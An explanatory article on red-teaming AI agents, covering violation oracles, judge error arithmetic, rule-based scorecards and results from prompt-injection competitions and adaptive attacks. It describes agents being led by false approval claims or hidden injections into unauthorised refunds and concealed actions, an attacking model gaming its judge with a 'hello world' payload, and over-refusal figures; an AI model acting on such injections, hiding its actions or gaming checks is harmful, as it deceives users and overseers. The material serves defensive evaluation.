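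The translation also exposes a gap in the rule. If the agent issues two $70 refunds for the same coat, neither exceeds $100, so the oracle finds no forbidden path. The shop has to decide whether this breaks R1. If it does, the oracle must add up the refunds for each order. Li and colleagues recommend writing every safety rule so that software can check it, and warn against phrases such as "when appropriate", which give an agent nothing definite to follow.

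### What SEFZ found

Li and colleagues collected 13,433 skills from the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. They selected 402 that stated explicit safety rules, could change something, handled sensitive resources and included working code. SEFZ found violations in 120 of these, or 29.9%. In 26 skills already in public use, it found previously unknown violations that Li and colleagues consider exploitable. By the time Li and colleagues submitted the paper, the skills' maintainers or the platform had confirmed three of the reports.

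Li and colleagues used only benign inputs. They excluded jailbreaks and injected instructions, and used a separate language model to reject any input that looked adversarial. But they allowed claims the agent couldn't verify, such as that a request was urgent or that someone else had approved it. An honest customer who misremembered a manager's promise could send the same message as the dishonest customer in the R1 test. Li and colleagues argue that a rule is defective if it fails whenever an agent accepts such a claim, even if nobody is acting in bad faith. The oracle checks only the agent's actions, so the sender's motives don't affect its verdict.

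Running the skills revealed problems that were hard to see in their text. A language model had rated the rules of all 402 skills for clarity, and in 46 of the 120 skills with violations, it had rated every rule as well written.

SEFZ found at least one violation in 29.9% of skills, which is different from the chance that an ordinary request will go wrong. SEFZ tried up to 50 inputs per skill, ran each one three times and merged the three traces, so a violation in any of the three runs counts. If an input causes a violation in 15% of runs, and the runs are independent, it will cause at least one violation in three runs about 39% of the time.

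Merging traces from several runs helps to find rare failures, but a scorecard that reports how often an agent breaks a rule should keep the runs separate. A merged trace could also join part of a path from one run to part of a path from another, so a tester should confirm that a violation appears in a single run before reporting it.

Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the search mattered, by removing them one at a time on a sample of 50 skills.

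| Version of SEFZ | Skills with a violation found |
|---|---|
| Full version | 17 |
| Without examples of earlier successes and failures | 12 |
| With operators and goals chosen at random | 11 |
| With fixed paraphrase templates in place of a language model | 8 |

These comparisons measure how well SEFZ finds inputs, not how accurate the oracle is, since the oracle stayed the same throughout. Li and colleagues observed very few errors caused by unsuitable labels but do not give an error rate.

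The forbidden path also guides the search. A trace scores one third if it contains the start of the path, two thirds if it also contains the end, and 1 if an unguarded chain connects them. SEFZ can therefore build on inputs that came close to a violation, and an attacker with the same oracle could do the same.

### Where a language model can still cause errors

The oracle always gives the same verdict on the same labelled trace. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 helps translate the rules and label the events, and its mistakes can make that verdict wrong.

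A translation error affects every run, so repeating the test doesn't help. Li and colleagues use the four-field form partly because a person can check it for such errors more easily than a model's free-form interpretation of a rule. One of their own examples still contains a questionable translation. The rule "API keys must never be transmitted" has no exceptions, but the forbidden path they wrote for it makes transmission acceptable if the user confirms. As written, the oracle would pass an agent that sent the key after asking the user and getting a yes.

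The shop could make the same mistake with R2. A customer cannot authorise the agent to show them someone else's data, so doing this should count as a violation even if there is a confirmation on the path. A person at the shop can check the translations of all three rules in a few minutes, which is far less work than reading thousands of traces.

Labelling errors make the oracle misjudge particular events. If labels are too broad, the oracle treats permitted actions as forbidden. For example, SEFZ gives the same label to posting a comment and to registering a web address for automatic notifications, so a rule against one could flag the other. If labels are too narrow, a small change in a tool's output can hide a violation. At the shop, R1 would miss "goodwill payments" made through a new tool if nobody labelled them as refunds.

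The shop can avoid most of these errors by writing the labels itself. SEFZ had to interpret hundreds of unfamiliar skills, but the shop already knows which tool issues refunds and where the amount appears, so a few lines of code can label those events without a language model. However, an oracle cannot check a rule that nobody has stated. SEFZ adds a few general rules, such as those on deletion and password use, but a shop has to state its own refund limit.

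### How judge errors distort a violation rate

Model judges are most misleading when violations are rare. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a judge reviews them all. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 18 of the 20 violations. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 runs without a violation, which is 49 runs. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are real violations.

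| | Judge flags the run | Judge passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No violation | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 67 runs, and 49 of them are false alarms. The observed violation rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. The false alarms outnumber the real violations because 980 runs contain no violation and only 20 do.

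If the tester knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct the total. The observed rate combines the violations that the judge catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In this example, that is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 ÷ 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%.

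The correction recovers the rate but doesn't identify which 18 of the 67 flagged runs are real violations. It is also sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. With the same 67 flags, a specificity of 94% would give a true rate of 0.8%, and a specificity of 96% would give 3.1%. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, people would have to label about 1,800 violation-free runs, which is more runs than the whole test contains.

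Chance adds further uncertainty. Even if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate runs from about 0.2% to 3.8%. An error-free oracle that found 20 violations in the same number of runs would give an interval of about 1.1% to 2.9%.

Having people review the flagged runs often takes less work. Here they would read 67 transcripts, confirm 18 violations and discard the rest. Dividing 18 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives 20 violations, without needing the specificity. The two violations the judge missed are harder to find. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 933 runs that passed, they would miss both about 80% of the time.

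Judge errors can also make an agent seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the developer changes the agent's tone, and the judge's specificity rises to 97% because the new replies sound less suspicious. The judge will then flag about 47 runs instead of 67, although the agent breaks the rule just as often. The correction also fails if a generator uses the judge's score as feedback, because the generator will keep inputs on which the judge's specificity is lower than it was on the sample used to measure it.

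### What is known about the reliability of model judges

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studied how much model judges agree with one another. An attacking model tried to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The same three models then scored the responses from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A median score of at least 4 counted as a jailbreak.

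The three judges agreed on the clearest cases, giving the decisive response a 4 or 5 in each of the four conversations that ended in a jailbreak. Most of their disagreements were over whether a refusal was firm or a softer one that acknowledged the topic. In one round, for example, two judges gave a refusal a 1 and the third gave it a 2. Such a disagreement doesn't affect whether the response counts as a jailbreak, but it would affect a generator that used the scores to choose its next input.

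Owiredu-Ashley also reports several rounds in which one judge's score alone would have produced the wrong result, and concludes that a panel is more reliable than a single judge. The study does not establish this, because no human labelled the responses and a judge who disagreed with the other two may have been right. The study was also too small to show whether models favour their own responses, and it tested text replies rather than an agent's actions.

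Owiredu-Ashley raises a further problem specific to safety tests. A judge model's own safety training may make it refuse to assess harmful material or score it too low, which would reduce its sensitivity. This is probably a smaller problem for R1, because a model would not normally refuse to read a refund record.

The value of a panel depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the panel flags a run if at least two of them do. If their errors are independent, the panel will catch about 19 of the 20 violations in the earlier example and raise only about seven false alarms. If all three make the same errors, it will catch 18 and raise 49, as one judge would. Judges can agree often in either case, so a tester needs human labels to tell which one applies.

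## How does a rule-violation scorecard differ from a payload list?

Once an oracle has judged every run, the tester can summarise the verdicts in a payload list, which marks the payloads that worked and gives an overall attack success rate. A rule-violation scorecard groups the same verdicts by rule and is useful for different things.

| | Payload list with results | Rule-violation scorecard |
|---|---|---|
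| What a row is | One attack text or file, and whether it worked | One rule, and how often the agent broke it |
| Denominator | Payloads tried | Runs that tested the rule |
| What a reader can do with it | Run the same attacks on another agent | See which rule needs a stronger control |
| How it ages | Developers block the texts or train models against them | The results expire when the agent changes, but the rules remain |
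| What it gives an attacker | Texts to send | The names of the weak rules |

### The shop's results, counted both ways

Suppose the shop's tester has 50 payloads, 30 aimed at R1 (no refund above $100 without a manager's approval) and 20 at R3 (no change of delivery address before an identity check). The tester runs each payload once and 10 succeed, so the attack success rate is 20%. Nine of the 10 break R1, all with rewordings of the same false claim that a manager has approved a refund, and the other breaks R3.

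The tester then adds 50 weak payloads, 25 aimed at each rule, and they all fail. The rate falls to 10 out of 100, or 10%, even though the agent is the same. If the tester had instead added 50 more rewordings that worked, the rate would have risen to 60%.

The scorecard below covers the same runs. It also includes R2, the rule against showing one customer's data to another, which the tester checked separately in 150 runs.

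| Rule | Violations with the first 50 payloads | Violations after adding 50 weak payloads |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 in 30 runs (30%) | 9 in 55 runs (16%) |
| R2 | 0 in 150 runs | 0 in 150 runs |
| R3 | 1 in 20 runs (5%) | 1 in 45 runs (2%) |

Padding a test with weak payloads lowers the percentages in a scorecard too. But R1 and R3 still count as broken, because one confirmed violation shows that the agent can break a rule, however many other attacks fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They accept that red-teaming can provide an "existence proof" of bad behaviour without measuring anything, and direct their criticism at comparisons of success rates.

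The overall rate can also exaggerate an improvement. Suppose the developer builds the approval check into the refund tool, so the agent can no longer break R1. The attack success rate on the original 50 payloads falls from 20% to 2%, but the agent is as likely as before to send a customer's parcel to a thief's address.

### The public competition on indirect prompt injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports a much larger test. The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each scenario specified an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could plant text, a harmful action and the criteria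 for success.

In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply. Ordinary code checked the action. A language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the code, and two used only the language model.

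Concealment matters because a user who notices the attack may be able to undo the damage. But a scorecard for R1 would count every unauthorised refund, including those the agent openly reported, which can make the count much higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action about 16% of the time, but its published success rate is 8.5% because only roughly half of those attacks also passed the check on the reply.

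The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and the organisers divided successes by all attempts, submitted or not. This gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions would give 12.8%.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers also counted the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, leaving out four from a preliminary round. Of the remaining 37 scenarios, this happened in 13 for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt, but in fewer than three times as many scenarios. A company choosing a model needs both figures, because an attack that rarely works can still do serious harm.

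The number of broken scenarios depends on how many attacks people try. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, so more attempts might well have broken more scenarios.

Many of the successful payloads were also near-copies of one another. The organisers found a group of 63 very similar texts, all from one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This group would take up 63 rows in a payload list, much as one false claim about a manager takes up nine rows in the shop's list.

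Attackers in the competition could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages they would rarely have in practice. The organisers therefore treat the success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent. They also ran each attack only once per model during the competition, so some successes may have been due to luck.

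### Why one model can have several success rates

Claude Opus 4.5 did much worse on another Gray Swan test, which used attacks already known to be strong. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The competition's 0.5% success rate included all the failed drafts that participants wrote while looking for an attack that worked.

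Failure rates also depend on the type of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of injections sent directly through chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in material an agent reads. A single combined rate would depend mostly on how many of each type the tester used.

The figures for repeated attempts on Opus 4.5 also show that an average can hide large differences between cases. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, so the model must have been easy to break in some cases and very hard in others. A developer needs to find the easy cases, and the average doesn't identify them.

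Chouldechova and colleagues describe how a comparison of jailbreak methods can be meaningless when the methods get different numbers of attempts. One earlier study reported that its method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for a rival. But the study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and picked the most promising one, while it generated only one response with the rival. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time.

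They then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, to Llama 2 7B, an old model, with a setting that made its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, although it used a different judge.

Some of the requests in that collection did not ask for anything forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests meant to test OpenAI's policy on political activities, and judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. A tester preparing a scorecard is more likely to notice this problem, because each success has to go in the row for a particular rule. If the shop's agent agrees to tell a customer how refunds work, the tester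 will find no rule that it has broken.

### Similar rates with different patterns of failure

Anthropic publishes both kinds of count for its own models. Its July 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5 covers attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

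| Setting | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |

The success rates in computer use and coding are almost identical, but the successes are distributed differently. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked, so a developer could start by investigating that scenario. In coding, about 45 successes were spread over 13 scenarios, which would give the developer more places to look.

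The two measures can move in opposite directions. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects material before the agent acts on it. The attack success rate in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The rates reflect only about 36 and 33 successful attempts, so chance could explain both changes. But a reader who saw only the success rate might conclude that the safeguard had helped a little.

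Several scenarios may involve the same breach, such as sending private files to a stranger, and one rule may apply to many kinds of task. The tester must therefore decide which rule each scenario tests before turning scenario results into a scorecard.

### What no violations in 150 runs means

The scorecard's row for R2 shows no violations in 150 runs. Suppose the tester drew 150 payloads at random from everything a particular generator can produce, and ran each one once on a fresh copy of the agent. If the true violation rate for such payloads is *p*, the probability of seeing no violations in *n* independent runs is

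(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 150 runs, the bound is about 3/150, or 2%.

That bound covers only the kind of attack the tester sampled. If all 150 payloads were chat messages from customers, the bound doesn't apply to instructions hidden in a product review. The runs must also be independent. If the tester had run 50 payloads three times each, the 150 runs would include only 50 different attacks. The tester could conclude only that fewer than about 6% of the generator's payloads would succeed at least once in three runs.

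An adaptive attacker doesn't choose payloads at random. If the generator can produce 10,000 payloads and exactly one of them breaks R2 every time, a random sample of 150 would miss it 98.5% of the time. The true violation rate for a random payload is 0.01%, well below the bound, but an attacker who finds that one payload can keep using it. The attacker may also write a payload that the generator can't produce.

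Even if the bound did apply to an attacker's payloads, a 2% chance of success per attempt would still matter, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

A public challenge in 2026 produced a much longer run of failures. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an email assistant with OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6, gave it a secret and invited people to extract the secret by email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded (Willison, 2026). The same formula would give an upper bound of 0.05%.

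The formula doesn't really fit, because participants could copy one another's ideas and were not a random sample of serious attackers. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) considers someone who patiently exchanges 20 emails with an agent more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. He also wants to test weaker models. Willison thinks the result fits a wider pattern of injections becoming much harder, but still advises against using an agent wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage.

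### When the attacks change and the agent does not

Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show how much a clean or nearly clean result can depend on which attacks are used. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent in AgentDojo's simulated applications. The agent used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the existing attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

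CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then asked red-teamers to develop attacks for that particular model. The red-teamers worked with some of the office tasks in AgentDojo, and CAISI tested their attacks on others that it had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and team-messaging applications, although nobody had designed them for those applications.

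CAISI also looked at individual goals. Across five of them, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, and the average rose to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. The goals varied widely in success rate and possible harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom.

The model in these tests is long out of date, but the lesson about testing still applies. Adaptive attacks have repeatedly defeated defences that passed tests on fixed lists of attacks. CAISI later found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models. It also helped analyse data from the Gray Swan competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such competitions are useful because people can tailor their attacks to a particular model, as real attackers do.

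Adaptive tests can also overstate the danger. Anthropic points out that Shade trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each one. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. The shop should therefore record who or what produced the attacks behind each row, what that attacker knew about the agent and how many attempts it made.

### How lists and scorecards age

Anthropic's reports show a fixed attack list going out of date. The company stopped reporting results on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from an earlier Gray Swan competition, because its models had scored perfectly or nearly perfectly for several releases and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. The replacement uses 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were selected because they worked on many models. On it, Anthropic found that an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus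 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The figures for that earlier competition also have an unclear denominator. The summary of a talk by Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives both a 100% attack success rate and one violation in every 25 chats. Both can be true only if the first figure counts something other than chats, such as the agents that someone managed to break.

Gray Swan replaces old attacks by holding new competitions. It opened its public platform, the Arena, in September 2024, when most of the targets were chatbots. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection AI, lists rounds of the indirect injection contest in late 2025, early 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. The main competition described above had a $40,000 prize fund. The company relaunched the Arena in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest and new scenarios each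 week (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

People who can write new attacks may be getting harder to find. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan now offers training for beginners.

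A scorecard goes out of date differently from a payload list. Its results apply to one version of the agent, so a new model, tool or prompt can make them out of date, but its rules usually last longer. If the shop still wants a manager to approve refunds above $100 next year, it can keep R1's row and oracle and update the results using new attacks.

### What each one gives an attacker

A payload list contains texts that an attacker can copy, some far more useful than others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the organisers selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

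This difference influenced what the organisers published. They released the scenarios and judging system so other researchers can test their own attacks, but withheld most of the attack texts. The 95 attacks they published worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights). Researchers can ask for an evaluation on the full set of 2,679 attacks. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says the 95 are safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems, and that withholding the others keeps the benchmark useful for future tests.

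Dziemian's argument does not cover people who use open models. The 95 attacks worked on Qwen, which anyone can download and build into an agent. When the organisers retested attacks from Qwen on other vulnerable models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time, although that range covers all the Qwen attacks they retested, not just the 95.

The shop's scorecard contains no attack texts. It would still help an attacker a little, by showing that false claims are more likely to get the agent to issue a refund than to change an address. The attacker would then have to work out what to write, which may be easy for R1 and difficult for an obscure weakness in a well-defended agent. If the shop publishes the scorecard after fixing R1 and R3, even this information is of little use.

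### Where a scorecard can mislead

A scorecard, like an oracle, can only cover rules that someone has written. The shop has rules about refunds but none about discount codes, so an agent that gave a dishonest customer a $140 code would pass all three tests. The Gray Swan competition included a subtler example, in which an attacker got an email assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. Many companies would forbid an assistant to delete or forward such a message but not think to forbid marking it as read. Testers can look through the traces for unexpected changes and ask the agent's owner whether they call for a new rule.

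Combining the rows into a single score requires judging how serious each violation is. Suppose the shop's current agent breaks R1 in 30% of runs and R3 in 5%, while a new version breaks each rule in 10%. If the two rules count equally, the new version is better, scoring 20 points against 35. If a violation of R3 counts five times as much, because a customer could lose their parcel, the current agent is better, scoring 55 points against 60. The test results don't determine which weighting is right. A shop that publishes a total should also publish the separate rows and the weights.

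A scorecard also needs to measure useful work, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of malicious requests, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5. But Sonnet 5 completed only 91.6% of the legitimate and dual-use tasks, while Opus 5 completed 99.8%. The shop could add a column for the share of legitimate requests that the agent completed.

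Excessive suspicion can be harder to count than refusal. When someone sent Irarrázaval's email assistant a screenshot and congratulated it on its Hacker News ranking, it thanked them but warned that the congratulations might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information. The assistant kept its secret, but a reply like that might annoy a shop's customers.

Readers can't check a scorecard without evidence. A shop could report no violations of R2 after running only a few weak attacks, or none at all. At a minimum, readers need to know which version of the agent was tested, how the oracle worked, where the attacks came from and how many runs there were. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. They add that these problems usually can't be corrected afterwards without very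 detailed records.

The shop can publish some of these records without revealing its payloads. In the competition, the language model that judged the replies received each conversation with the attacker's text removed. The shop could similarly release a trace that shows an order lookup followed by a $140 refund with no approval, and leave out the customer's message. Readers could confirm that the refund broke R1, but they would have to trust the shop that the run took place. The shop could remove that need for trust by giving the payloads to an outside tester who repeats the runs, as the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI can do with the full competition data.

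## Do public techniques and an oracle help defenders?

A team that keeps its payloads private can still publish the techniques behind them and the oracle that judged the runs. A supporter of that kind of release can argue as follows:

1. Attackers already have the techniques.
2. Many defenders cannot tell whether their own agents break the rules.
3. A published oracle lets them find out.
4. A defender who has measured a failure can fix it and test again.
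5. Publishing techniques and oracles together therefore helps defence more than attack.

All four premises are empirical, including the premise that a published oracle lets defenders find failures. An oracle is by definition whatever decides that a run ended in a violation, but one written for its developers' own agent may not work on a defender's. Three of the premises are about defenders, and the fourth needs evidence of what attackers know and use.

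The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that defenders could not do as well by testing in private. If they could, evidence that testing works would not support publication.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders need offensive AI as well. They reason that skilled attackers used to be scarce and saved tailored attacks for valuable targets, whereas AI agents can now attack thousands of targets cheaply. The safeguards that developers build into their models don't stop an attacker who controls an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This argument supports giving defenders such tools, but a developer could do that without publishing them, by restricting access to people it has identified.

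### What defenders lack

Public oracles for agents exist, for example in AgentDojo, but none contains the invented shop's rules. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, explains that no single oracle can cover every prompt injection because an attacker may want anything that the user doesn't want, even something as minor as a reply in another language.

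A published oracle is therefore mostly a template for other companies. Suppose a bicycle-hire firm requires a supervisor's approval before its agent waives a damage charge above $50. The firm could adapt the shop's oracle for R1, which detects a refund above $100 with no manager's approval before it, by changing the tool, the amount and the record of approvals. The firm would also inherit some less obvious decisions, such as rejecting an approval that arrives after the payment.

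Defenders face other obstacles besides missing oracles. NVIDIA's AI Red Team assessed several agents over six months and kept finding the same four weaknesses: no access control, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limits on outgoing network traffic, and passwords or keys stored as plain text. A developer can find most of these by reading the agent's configuration. Some of the agents' owners may not have looked, and others may have known about the weaknesses and not fixed them.

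Cost and a lack of data can also prevent testing. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, NVIDIA researchers Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen presented AgentBreaker, an attack generator that SC Media (2026) describes as open-source. It queries an agent for a list of its tools, searches for weak points, attacks them and adapts after each failure. Lanyado and Cohen claim that a run costs 75 to 125 times less with a small open model fine-tuned for the task than with a leading commercial model.

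They estimate that an average scan costs about $0.69 with commercial models and $0.007 with the small one. For a company with 150,000 agents, the number the research firm Gartner expects large companies to have by 2028, one round of scans would cost about $100,000 with commercial models or just over $1,000 with the small one. The shop has one agent, so it would save 68 cents per scan, and even 1,000 scans with a commercial model would cost it $690. The savings matter mainly to companies with many agents and to attackers, who would pay the same low price.

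Fine-tuning raised the share of vulnerable tools that the small model exploited across 30 test agents from 52.4% to 66.1%, close to Claude Opus 4.5's 68.2%. Lanyado and Cohen had found no suitable public dataset to train it on, so they built 4,500 mock agents, selected 1,000 that differed enough from one another, and collected about 5,000 training examples by attacking them. Defenders lacked public material, but NVIDIA could make its own, which a small company probably could not do.

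Lanyado and Cohen also had trouble with their oracle. At one stage the attacking model avoided a harmful task by writing a payload that only printed "hello world". The output matched what was expected, so the judge recorded a successful attack. They had to change the judge to check whether the attack had any real effect. A team that downloaded a well-tested oracle could avoid such mistakes.

### The software precedent

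Ordinary software offers the best precedent for publishing both the tools and the oracle. Many memory errors do not cause a crash, so the simple oracle that Miller's students used would miss them. A program may read a few bytes past the end of a buffer (a block of memory reserved for some data) and keep running, even if those bytes contain part of another user's password.

A sanitizer, a set of checks that a compiler adds to a program, makes such errors visible by stopping the program when it makes an illegal memory access. The fuzzer then records a crash. A sanitizer contains no attack, and the same one works on a wide range of programs.

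Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free service announced in December 2016, runs open fuzzers, including AFL++, with sanitizers on open-source projects. Five months after the announcement, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service had found more than 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By Google's latest official count, from May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

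These numbers strongly support the premise that a defender can fix a measured failure, at least for software. One reason is that the oracle is accurate. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false-positive rate, whereas scanners that rely entirely on AI agents often send developers reports of bugs that don't exist.

Kilian and Ingram also acknowledge that finding more bugs gives maintainers more fixes to write. In July 2026 Google began attaching AI-written patches to reports of memory errors in C and C++ programs. Before sending a patch, Google's system checks that the program still compiles, the crash is gone and the program's other tests still pass. For now, Google's engineers also review each patch.

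Here too, a clean result does not rule out bugs. In 2024 OSS-Fuzz found a memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that had probably been there for two decades. It found the error using AI-written fuzz targets, the code that connects the fuzzer to OpenSSL. Google said that the existing targets, written by people, could not have found it, and that running a line of code in a test does not guarantee that the function containing it is free of bugs (The Hacker News, 2024).

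Google's figures show that open tools can support defence on a very large scale, but they don't measure how much attackers gained. Attackers can run the same fuzzers on the same public code, and the figures leave out bugs that attackers found first and kept to themselves. OSS-Fuzz also reports its new findings to maintainers privately, so it is a better precedent for publishing a method and an oracle than for publishing a list of attacks that still work.

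### Why a fix to a model may not last

Adding a missing length check stops every input that would have overrun the buffer at that point. The fix lasts unless someone removes it, and the maintainer can keep the old crashing input as a test. Training a model to resist false claims of approval only makes it less likely to accept claims like those in the training data, and a different wording may still work.

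OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an early version of the company's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, discovered a new class of direct prompt injection that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. After further training, OpenAI got the rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a correct patch for a memory bug stops exploits of that bug entirely.

Nearly all of an agent's failures are also intermittent, which makes them harder to fix and to retest. Even in OSS-Fuzz, most bugs that don't recur reliably remain unfixed.

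The comparison with software is stronger when the fix is outside the model. NVIDIA recommends access controls, sandboxes and network limits enforced by ordinary code, because attackers routinely get past prompt instructions and model judges. If the shop built the approval check into its refund tool, no chat message could get a $140 refund past it, and the shop could rerun its R1 oracle to confirm that the control works.

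Some rules can't be enforced by blocking a tool call. If the shop told its agent never to recommend a competitor, it would have to rely on the model's training or on a second model that checks each reply. The premise that defenders can fix what they measure is close to true for R1 but much weaker for a rule like this.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often strengthen a model through adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that worked and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a larger collection of attacks did not produce a stronger model.

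He and colleagues ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. Both generators learn by reinforcement, earning a reward when an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

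They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 tasks from AgentDojo. They used three attacks that were not used in training: one fixed attack and two search programs that repeatedly rewrote their attacks, with around 250 attempts per task. The score was based on the most successful attack, which hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks and the agent trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

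He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second training method. In reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy the actions it took when there was no attack. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column covers PIPETTE, the team's own generator.

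| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

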